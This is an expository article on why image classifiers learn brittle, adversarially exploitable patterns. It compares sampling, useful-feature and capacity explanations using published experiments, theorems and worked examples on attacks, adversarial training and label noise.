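# Non-robust features and the limits of data and capacity: why neural networks learn brittle patterns

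## Adversarial examples, brittle patterns and three explanations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a human still sees the original class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The noise changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to the eye, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

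GoogLeNet classified ordinary photographs well, so it had learned patterns that distinguish one animal from another. Evidently, a change that no viewer would notice can disrupt some of those patterns. A "brittle pattern" is anything a model relies on that a small perturbation can reverse, whether or not the pattern helps the model label new images.

Researchers disagree about why networks learn brittle patterns. According to the sampling explanation, the cause is training sets that are finite or contain wrong labels. According to the useful-feature explanation, many brittle patterns are real regularities, which networks learn because they predict labels on new data. According to the capacity explanation, a model with too few parameters or dimensions cannot represent the task robustly, so it learns brittle patterns instead. The disagreement matters in practice because a larger or cleaner training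 set fixes the problem only if the sampling explanation is right.

### Attacks, budgets and accuracy

An attack needs a limit, because unlimited changes could turn a picture of a panda into one of a gibbon. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, is the largest change allowed to the input. Researchers mainly measure the change in two ways. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* that these measures are substitutes for human visual sensitivity, which is hard to put into a formula. A reasonable budget therefore depends on the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed ε = 0.25 per pixel. Nearly every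 pixel is either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell 3s from 7s. Its standard accuracy was 98.4%, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

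Accuracy collapses because small changes to many pixels add up. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, so an attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel by ε in whichever direction worsens the score. With n pixels and an average weight magnitude of m, the score moves by εmn. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and ε = 0.25, the total shift is 196 times the average weight magnitude, although no pixel has moved by more than a quarter of its range. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that about half of MNIST digits were still classified correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, while deliberate perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy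 to zero.

To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes repeated smaller steps and brings the result back inside the budget after each one. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses typical settings of ten steps of 2/255 per pixel within a total L∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker can also choose a target class and follow the gradient towards it. A single step finds the worst perturbation on a linear model, but even PGD is not guaranteed to find it on a deep network, so a reported robust accuracy may fall under a better attack.

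A perturbation transfers when it is made for one model but also fools another model trained separately. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then computed the smallest perturbations that fooled the first network on every test image and tested the second network on the perturbed images. It misclassified 5.9% of them, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. A simple explanation for the increase from 5.9% to 43% is that the smallest perturbations barely cross the first network's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary is enough to undo them, but their direction harms both networks. Because the networks had no training images in common, quirks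 of one training sample cannot easily explain why the same direction harms both.

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number L that grows with the model's error. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack can find:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

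Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x an input with label y, 𝒟 the data distribution, and Δ(x) the set of perturbations δ within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used a milder method that gave clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss. Their MNIST network's error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same magnitude barely helped, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4%.

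The results of that experiment call for caution, because perturbations made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than perturbations made for the adversarially trained network itself. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes this kind of effect as a symptom of gradient masking, in which training flattens the gradient that the attacker follows but doesn't remove the errors.

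Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried on three kinds of network, and suggested that these examples lie in tiny pockets, scattered through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this explanation a year later because, when they moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances. They also tested whether combining networks would average out each one's individual quirks, and found that an attack on an ensemble of twelve still produced 91.1% errors. By 2017 OpenAI counted only two defences with a significant effect, one of them adversarial training, and reported that attackers with more computing power could break both. In May 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) moved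 the argument from the models to the data. The online journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper and published six that August. In their overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced central experiments.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

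Ilyas and colleagues defined terms for the dispute. They consider a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a real number, such as a score for how furry an image is. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Without this scaling, doubling a feature's values would make it look twice as informative.

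A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than 0, if it correlates with the true label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\;\ge\;\rho$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label, and the formula averages it over all the data that the distribution could produce. A feature is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the worst permitted perturbation for every input:

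$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\,w(x,y)\,\right]\;\ge\;\gamma,\qquad\text{where}\quad w(x,y)\;=\;\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

Here "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach, so w measures how well the feature still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation of that input. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. So it predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but its average correlation with the label turns negative under attack.

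Suppose a feature takes only the values +1 and −1 on natural images and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If an attacker within the budget can push its value by at most 0.1, the correlation under attack is 0.8 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can push the value by 2, the correlation becomes −1.1, and a model that relies on the feature will do worse than one that ignores it. The feature is equally useful on natural images in both cases. A feature that is robust at a small budget ε may fail at a larger one.

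In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and outputs its sign. Standard training rewards correlation between that sum and the label, whether it comes from robust or non-robust features. A human would look for ears or a tail, but training does not favor these over an equally predictive texture that nobody can see.

The definition of usefulness refers to the whole distribution 𝒟, and a model never has access to that. It has n training examples, on which the correlation is

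$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, f(x_i)$$

In a training set of n images, even a feature with no real connection to the label will correlate with it slightly by chance, typically by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 images and 0.001 for a million. One such correlation does little harm. But a large network can choose among an enormous number of functions, including some that combine many chance correlations to fit the training labels almost perfectly. These combinations are worthless on new images. A pattern learned by overfitting is therefore not "useful" as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, however well it performs on the training set.

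The term "brittle pattern" covers two kinds of pattern. A sampling artefact correlates with labels only in the particular training set, by chance or because some labels are wrong. A useful non-robust feature correlates with the true label across the distribution. Both can cause a confident wrong answer after an invisible change, so the failure alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible. Nakkiran calls the formal definition of non-robust features "vacuous", and Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built a feature that satisfies it just by mixing a robust, useful feature with a useless one.

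### Who holds which explanation

The sampling explanation resembles some of the earliest proposals. Goodfellow and colleagues describe early accounts that attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, and Ilyas and colleagues list "statistical fluctuations in the training data" among the causes proposed in earlier work. Szegedy and colleagues doubted the explanation from the start because their perturbations carried over to networks trained on other images. Nakkiran defended it most clearly in the 2019 discussion. He constructed a toy task in which a finite training set with wrong labels makes a network brittle, even though the task itself has no vulnerable direction. He claimed that this explains some adversarial examples, but not all.

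Ilyas and colleagues are the main proponents of the useful-feature explanation. They argue that networks are vulnerable to attack because they respond to "well-generalizing features in the data". This easily explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two models trained on the same task will find many of the same predictive features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made part of this argument. They proposed that networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same task, and that this classifier's weights stay stable across training subsets because learning algorithms generalise. As evidence, they compared different models' mistakes on the same adversarial examples. When a deep network and a linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed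 less often, in 54.3% of such cases, with a network built from radial basis functions, which are units that respond only near a stored point. The usefulness of non-robust features is still disputed, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions it.

The capacity explanation also comes partly from the 2014 paper. A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot stay flat around each training image and still give different images different labels. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear models lack the capacity to resist attack, whereas a network with a hidden layer and enough units can at least represent a robust function. They added that training is not guaranteed to find such a function, and that a low-capacity model need not make confident mistakes. Their shallow radial-basis network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence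 on those mistakes was only 1.2%. Later versions of the explanation measure capacity by the number of parameters or, as in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), by the number of dimensions in which a network stores its features.

The *Distill* discussion used a simpler division into two "worlds", which Nakkiran took from Ilyas and colleagues. In World 1, adversarial examples are bugs that exploit directions irrelevant to the classification, and they exist because classifiers behave badly on inputs unlike natural images. In World 2, they exploit directions that are useful for the classification. A perturbation that changes a classifier's label from dog to cat then uses features related to cats, so it should also fool other classifiers that distinguish the two animals.

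What a developer should do depends on which world applies. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) observed that World 1 would be good news, because better models that overfit less might also be robust. In World 2, even a model with no bugs would remain vulnerable. They did not claim that every adversarial example belongs to World 2 or that the dataset alone is responsible, and they allowed that only certain architectures may be able to learn the non-robust features. Nakkiran held that both worlds are real. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still uses the distinction, reserving the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of model weights without using non-robust features.

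The sampling explanation belongs to World 1 and the useful-feature explanation to World 2. The capacity explanation does not fit neatly into either. A model that is too small may respond erratically to meaningless directions, which would be a bug. It may also have too few parameters to learn a robust feature, and so learn a simpler, brittle one that predicts labels.

### What each explanation predicts

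Four changes to the training set-up separate the explanations.

| Change | Sampling explanation | Useful-feature explanation | Capacity explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training set grows without limit | Brittle patterns fade | Brittle patterns remain | Brittle patterns remain if the model stays the same size |
| Someone corrects the wrong labels | Brittle patterns fade where wrong labels caused them | Little change | Little change, or a modest gain |
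| The model grows | No gain, possibly a loss | No gain from size alone | Robust accuracy can rise |
| A new model trains on the perturbations alone | It fails on ordinary images | It succeeds on ordinary images | Depends on what the small model had learned |

The row on training data reflects the fact that chance correlations shrink as 1/√n. A hundred times more data makes each of them ten times weaker, while a real correlation keeps its size and the model only estimates it more precisely. Extra data therefore gives a model no reason to drop a predictive feature. It also doesn't fix a shortage of parameters, and may make it worse by adding examples that the same model has to fit. The sampling explanation predicts that brittleness fades with more data, but a model that grows along with its training set and keeps fitting every wrong label could stay brittle at any size. If some brittle patterns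 come from chance correlations and others from real ones, robust accuracy should rise with more data and then level off below standard accuracy.

Label cleaning tests a narrower part of the sampling explanation. Correcting labels removes the patterns a network learned to fit mislabelled images, but not chance correlations among correctly labelled ones. A useful non-robust feature would remain after cleaning and might even appear more predictive. Under the capacity explanation, cleaning helps indirectly, because a model that no longer has to fit exceptions can use its parameters for other patterns.

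The effect of model size is harder to interpret because a bigger network has more room for both a robust solution and accidental patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues saw signs of both when they widened their MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Under ordinary training, the wider network overfitted slightly, with a test error of 1.14% against 0.94% for the narrower one. With adversarial training and a changed stopping rule, its average test error fell to 0.782%. A fair test of the capacity explanation therefore has to combine changes in model size with adversarial training, since standard training does not optimize for robustness. If adversarially trained models become more robust as they grow, that supports a capacity limit, but it does not show that brittle patterns are useless for prediction.

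The most direct test of usefulness is to train a model on perturbations alone. An experimenter perturbs an image of a dog until an existing model answers "cat", labels it "cat", and repeats this for a whole training set, so that the images look mislabelled to a human. The experimenter then trains a new model on this set and tests it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Engstrom and colleagues explain in their reply why the new model should fail in World 1. It would learn to depend on a direction that mattered only to the first model and has no bearing on natural images. If the perturbations carry real features of cats, the new model should recognise real cats. The capacity explanation makes no firm prediction until its proponents specify whether the small model had learned predictive shortcuts or noise. Ilyas and colleagues ran this test and reported that the new model did generalise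 to ordinary images.

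## How small or mislabelled training sets produce brittle patterns

Writers on adversarial examples often merge two claims about training data. One is that a model needs more examples to reach high robust accuracy than high standard accuracy. The other is that brittle patterns are sampling artefacts, which a model learns only because its training set is small or partly mislabelled. Neither claim implies the other. If a task has a useful non-robust feature that is easy to learn and a robust feature that is hard to learn, robust accuracy takes more data even though the brittle pattern is a real regularity. And a few wrong labels can make a network brittle even on an easy task for which it has far more examples than it needs.

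### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied the need for data in a task simple enough for exact calculation. Every input is a list of d numbers, which stand in for pixels. To generate an example, they pick the label y as +1 or −1 with equal chance and then draw the input from a Gaussian distribution around the mean of that class:

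$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector θ has length √d, so a typical pixel's mean has magnitude about 1, with opposite signs in the two classes. The noise is independent across pixels and has standard deviation σ in each. When σ is much larger than 1, a single pixel is weak evidence of the label, but thousands of pixels together are enough to determine it.

One labelled example is enough for high standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the input by its label, uses the result as weights, and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this classifier very probably has an error of at most 1% if the noise level σ is below a constant times d^(1/4), where d is the input dimension. In the weighted sum, the products of the true means all have the same sign and add up to d. The products of noise with noise have random signs and mostly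 cancel, leaving about σ²√d. This is smaller than d when σ² is smaller than √d, which is where the exponent 1/4 comes from.

For robust accuracy the learner has to average several label-weighted examples. It reaches a robust error of 1% once their number n exceeds a constant times ε²√d, for budgets up to 1/4. The main theorem is a lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm, however much computing power it uses. When σ is a constant times d^(1/4), the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if

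$$n \;\le\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

For a fixed attack budget, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows with the input dimension d as √d, up to a logarithmic factor, while one example is enough for standard accuracy. With fewer examples than robust accuracy requires, a trained classifier does almost no better against an attacker than one that always gives the same answer, which has an error of one half.

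### A worked example

In one example, images have d = 10,000 pixels, each class has a mean of +1 or −1 in every pixel, the noise is σ = 5, and the L∞ budget is 0.3. The classifier's weights are the label-weighted average of n training examples, so each weight equals the true mean, +1 or −1, plus an estimation error with standard deviation 5/√n.

The best attack on a linear classifier lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so an input is safe only if its score is larger than that:

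$$y\,\langle w, x\rangle \;>\; \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

With one training example, the average score is 10,000, because each of the 10,000 pixels contributes 1 on average. The weight vector has length √(10,000 × (1 + 25)) ≈ 510, so pixel noise of 5 gives the score a standard deviation of 5 × 510 = 2,550. The average score is 3.9 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time. But the average absolute weight is 4.07, so the attack lowers the score by 0.3 × 10,000 × 4.07 ≈ 12,210. The average falls to −2,210, which is 0.87 standard deviations below zero, and the classifier is right on only 19% of inputs.

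With 25 training examples, the estimation error in each weight has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5. The average absolute weight falls to 1.17, so the attack removes only 3,500. The remaining 6,500 is about nine standard deviations above zero.

| Training examples | Average score | Standard deviation of the score | Removed by the attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
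| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 12,210 | 99.99% | 19% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,840 | 8,800 | nearly 100% | 74% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 6,460 | nearly 100% | 99.6% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 710 | 3,500 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| No limit | 10,000 | 500 | 3,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The one-example classifier is a very poor estimate of θ, with the wrong sign in 42% of the pixels. This hardly matters on ordinary inputs, because the noise in a new input is unrelated to the errors in the weights, so their effects mostly cancel across the pixels. An attacker changes every pixel in the direction that opposes its weight, whether that weight reflects the class mean or only an estimation error, so the individually harmless effects of ten thousand errors add up.

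The same reasoning gives the √d in the theorem. When the errors are large, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, and the attack succeeds if ε times this exceeds the average contribution of a pixel, which is 1. The learner therefore needs at least roughly 0.64ε²σ² examples, and σ² grows as √d if the noise is as large as standard accuracy allows. In the example, robust accuracy passes 50% between one and two examples, so little extra data is needed. With 100 million pixels and σ = 50, one example would still give over 99.99% standard accuracy, but robust accuracy would pass 50% only after about 150 examples.

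These values of σ and ε lie outside the range for which Schmidt and colleagues prove their upper bounds, because the proofs use conservative constants. The arithmetic above does not depend on those proofs, but it covers only the learner that averages. Proving the lower bound for all learners requires a different argument.

### Why no learning algorithm escapes

Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random and consider what anyone could know about it after seeing n examples. The examples leave a range of possible values around a best guess. Without the exact θ, a new input of class +1 looks like a draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on that guess, and an input of class −1 looks like a draw from the same distribution centred on the guess's negative. If no pixel of the best guess is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the guess from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of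 class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can separate them.

With few examples, the best guess stays small because noisy data should be given little weight. A typical pixel of the guess has size √(n/(σ² + n)). The bound includes a logarithm because the attack has to fit all d pixels within the budget, and the largest of d random values grows slowly with d. For the worked example's d and σ, with θ drawn at random and one training example, the typical pixel of the guess is about 0.2 and the largest is about 0.8. The theorem therefore rules out reliable robustness at a budget of about 0.8 or more, but leaves open whether a better learner than averaging could succeed at 0.3.

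Because the perturbation depends only on the training examples, it fools every model that anyone could train on them. Schmidt and colleagues present this as a simple case of transfer, but it is narrower than the transfer Szegedy and colleagues observed between two networks with no training images in common. In the worked example, an attack on a classifier trained on one example lowers that classifier's score by 12,210, but lowers the score of a classifier trained on a different example by only about 480. With 25 examples each, the two figures are 3,500 and about 2,050. Estimation errors differ between training sets, so an attack that exploits them does not carry over. The part of the attack that carries over comes from the class means, which both classifiers have learned correctly.

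Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust accuracy can require more data than standard accuracy. In their model, the classifier is brittle only because of estimation errors from a limited training sample. Every pixel is a robust feature at a budget of 0.3, because an attacker can shift its mean from 1 to 0.7 but cannot reverse its sign. However, the researchers built the task that way, so the theorem does not establish that brittle patterns in photographs have the same origin.

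### When the extra examples are not needed

The gap between standard and robust accuracy depends on the distribution, as Schmidt and colleagues show with a second task in which every pixel is exactly +1 or −1. Each pixel matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is about d^(−1/4). One example again suffices for standard accuracy. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples to withstand perturbations of the sizes that matter for them, and none has a small robust error once ε exceeds 3τ. This shortage of data affects only linear models. A slightly different model solves the problem with one example by first rounding every pixel back to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then applying the linear classifier.

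Handwritten digits, such as those in the MNIST dataset, resemble this second task because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, the network needed significantly fewer images to reach the same robust accuracy. Thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also trained networks on subsets of three image collections to see how robust accuracy grows with data, and those results appear later with the evidence on larger training sets.

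The additional examples do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into how often the model is wrong on ordinary inputs and how often a perturbation changes its answer. Measuring the second part does not require true labels, so unlabelled inputs can reduce it. The worked example makes this plausible. A classifier trained on one labelled input labels new inputs correctly 99.99% of the time, so it could label 24 more itself, and the average of all 25 would be robust. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates the gap as a factor of √d/log d and notes that unlabelled samples can replace labelled ones.

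How much more data robust learning needs than standard learning depends on the setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that receives labelled demonstrations as part of its input. When the perturbation budget leaves only a small margin between the classes, the transformer needs one demonstration to come close to the best possible standard error, but on the order of √d to come close to the best possible robust error. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that when the learner must cope with every possible distribution, robustness increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

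The results are compatible because they compare different things. Even without an attacker, a learner that must find a linear boundary under any distribution needs a number of examples proportional to d, or on the order of 10,000 in the worked example. The Gaussian task needs unusually few examples for high standard accuracy, and requiring robustness removes part of that advantage. Schmidt and colleagues had left the distribution-free case open. Together, the theorems support a narrower claim about data, that robust accuracy needs more examples on tasks where many weak signals let a learner reach high standard accuracy with few. None of them covers wrong labels, the other way a training set can mislead a learner.

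### Adversarial squares

Nakkiran's "adversarial squares" show what wrong labels can do when data is plentiful. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels) and is either plain white (every value near +1) or plain black (every value near −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier that only checks whether an image is light or dark separates white from black perfectly. It also withstands perturbations of up to ε = 0.9, because white values are at least 0.9 and a perturbation of that size cannot push them below zero.

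Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels. About 1,000 of those labels were wrong, so the network had memorised nearly all of the wrong ones. A perturbation of ε = 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image, although there is a classifier that resists a perturbation 90 times larger. When he stopped training after one epoch (one pass through the data), the network was robust.

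Both wrong labels and pixel noise are essential. Wrong labels give the network something to memorise, and pixel noise makes each image slightly different, so the network can recognise a mislabelled white image by its particular noise and classify it as black. If all white images were identical, no function could give them different labels. The network's output has to change over a very short distance, because correctly labelled white images surround the mislabelled one. Nakkiran describes this as a need for a high Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which the output changes with the input. The capacity explanation covers how many parameters a network needs to fit such exceptions less steeply.

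A network that memorises mislabelled images is necessarily somewhat brittle. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each value, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.2 can turn any white test image into an exact copy of a mislabelled white training image. A network that memorised that training image will call the copy black. The observed threshold is 0.01, which is twenty times smaller, so most of the squares network's fragility comes from how it fitted the wrong labels rather than from the mere fact that it fitted them.

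Nakkiran's adversarial squares experiment supports the claim that brittle patterns can be sampling artefacts, but not the claim that robustness needs more data, because its 10,000 images were enough to produce a robust classifier after one epoch. In their published reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that the experiment shows overfitting can cause adversarial examples.

### A guarantee of vulnerability

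*How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) generalises the argument about copying a mislabelled neighbour into a theorem about any classifier that fits its training set perfectly. "Benign overfitting" is the finding that large networks can memorise wrong labels and still do well on new images.

Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains inputs of only one true class, and that each holds at least a share c₂/k. Someone draws m training examples and flips each label with probability η. If

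$$m \;\ge\; \frac{k}{\eta\,c_2}\,\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an error of at least c₁ against perturbations of size 2ρ. The proof is short. With that many examples, every ball very probably contains at least one mislabelled training example. Any other input in the ball lies within 2ρ of it, so the attacker can move the input onto the mislabelled example and obtain the wrong answer.

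Adversarial squares fit the theorem exactly because the images lie in two balls of radius 0.1, one around pure white and one around pure black. At 10% label noise and δ = 1%, the theorem requires (2/0.1) × log(200) ≈ 106 training images. With 99% probability, a classifier that fits 106 such images perfectly therefore fails on every test image under perturbations of size ε = 0.2.

The inequality puts a lower limit on m. A larger training set makes the guarantee stronger because it places a wrong label near more of the inputs. In the Gaussian task, more examples reduce the errors because the learner averages them, so correct labels outweigh wrong ones. A learner that fits the training set perfectly instead keeps every wrong label, however many correct ones surround it. The theorem therefore supports the artefact claim for wrong labels, and implies that more data of the same quality will not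 remove those artefacts from a network that continues to fit every label.

The theorem is less informative about photographs because it requires many inputs to be close to each other. Two pictures of different dogs differ by far more than the perturbations usually allowed, and covering all dog pictures with small balls would take an astronomical number of balls. Sanyal and colleagues remark that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them.

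### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested a four-layer network on a small task built from one picture of a 0 and one picture of a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was a copy of one picture with added Gaussian noise, and a chosen fraction of the labels was wrong. With noise of variance 0.1, the copies were so alike that the network could not tell the mislabelled ones apart. Its training error stayed high, and its test error and adversarial error stayed low. With a variance of 0.5, the network memorised every wrong label, and its adversarial error rose even more than its test error. At 0.3, the test error remained very low, but the adversarial error rose rapidly as soon as memorisation began. The wrong labels were present at every noise level, so the rise in error came from fitting them.

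When Sanyal and colleagues plotted the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples whose given label matched the network's mistake. This is the theorem's copying mechanism at work in a trained network. They also replaced a fraction of the labels in the full MNIST set, and ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 with three common network designs. In each case, adversarial error rose sharply as the share of wrong labels grew, while test error rose much more slowly.

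Those experiments add label noise on purpose, so they show what wrong labels can do, but not how much harm the wrong labels already in a dataset cause. In the preprint of *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) report finding wrong labels in ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 by inspecting by hand every training image that their adversarially trained models misclassified. Ordinary training had fitted all the wrong labels they found and adversarial training had fitted none, but the search would miss any wrong label that the adversarially trained models had also fitted.

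Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of MNIST's training labels, then trained one network in the ordinary way and another adversarially with ε = 0.3. The ordinary network fitted every label. The adversarially trained network missed 997, of which 994 were among the randomised ones. This shows that the labels adversarial training fails to fit are nearly always noise. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 8,100 labels must have been wrong, allowing for the tenth of random labels that were correct by chance. The adversarially trained network therefore still memorised roughly seven out of eight of the wrong labels.

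On natural data, adversarial training also leaves some correctly labelled training images misclassified. A network cannot easily distinguish a mislabelled dog from a rare kind of dog, because both look unlike everything else with the same label. Sanyal and colleagues measured how much a model's success on a training image depends on having seen that image. The dependence was higher than average for images that adversarially trained models misclassified but ordinary models fitted. The adversarially trained models also misclassified test images that resembled those rare cases. In the preprint, ordinary training of a ResNet-50 gave 99.98% accuracy on unmodified training images and 95.25% on test images. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 1.0 reduced these figures to 86.03% and 81.62%. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) includes a theorem about a model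 trained adversarially on a mixture of normal and hard examples. As the number of hard training examples rises, the model's standard accuracy on hard test examples rises, but its robust accuracy on them falls. Adding correctly labelled data can therefore lower robust accuracy if the added examples are unusual.

### Later results on label noise

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger guarantee that fitting label noise creates adversarial errors, and extends it to any data distribution. According to the paper, random label errors do nearly as much harm as if an opponent chose which labels to corrupt. In its experiments, however, human annotators' mistakes were less harmful than the uniformly random ones that Nakkiran and Sanyal and colleagues used. A plausible reason is that mislabelled photographs in real datasets are often ambiguous, so fitting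 them distorts the boundary only where the classes already meet. Estimates based on random flips therefore probably overstate how much brittleness wrong labels cause in real datasets.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion to Sanyal and colleagues through a different argument. It proves that a model which fits noisy data can generalise well while its error under attack grows without bound, even when the true function is robust. Inherent fragility in the task therefore cannot explain the result.

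Fitting noisy labels does not always make a model brittle. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Chen and colleagues that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible standard and robust error, if the perturbations are moderate. In high dimensions, independent examples lie far apart, so a mislabelled example may be out of reach of every test input, in which case the copying attack fails. Whether wrong labels cause brittleness therefore depends on the distances between examples, the perturbation budget and the training method. Theory has not settled this question for ordinary deep networks. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) observes that work on overfitted models deals almost exclusively with linear regression, and lists as open whether overfitting makes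 ordinarily trained networks more vulnerable.

Sanyal and colleagues show that a classifier can be brittle even when its training labels are clean. They construct a task without label noise in which the data lie in small discs on a grid and a straight line can separate the two classes. With enough examples, a linear classifier's error on unperturbed inputs approaches zero, but its adversarial error never falls below a small positive value. A classifier that checks whether the sum of the grid coordinates is odd or even has no error of either kind. More data would not remove the linear classifier's weakness, which comes from the family of functions the learner can choose from and is therefore closer to the capacity explanation.

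In the preprint, Sanyal and colleagues also tested whether more informative labels reduce adversarial error. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes, which belong to broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 on the broad groups and another on the fine classes, then scored both on the broad groups. The network trained on fine labels had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget. Both networks saw the same images, and the broad labels were correct, so the improvement did not come from removing label noise.

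### Early stopping as a test

Researchers can test the sampling explanation by checking when a network becomes brittle during training. The network should learn a real regularity early, because doing so reduces the loss on thousands of images at once, and memorise a wrong label late, because that helps on only one image. A network stopped early should therefore be robust if brittle patterns are memorised labels, but if they are useful non-robust features, it should be brittle as soon as it is accurate.

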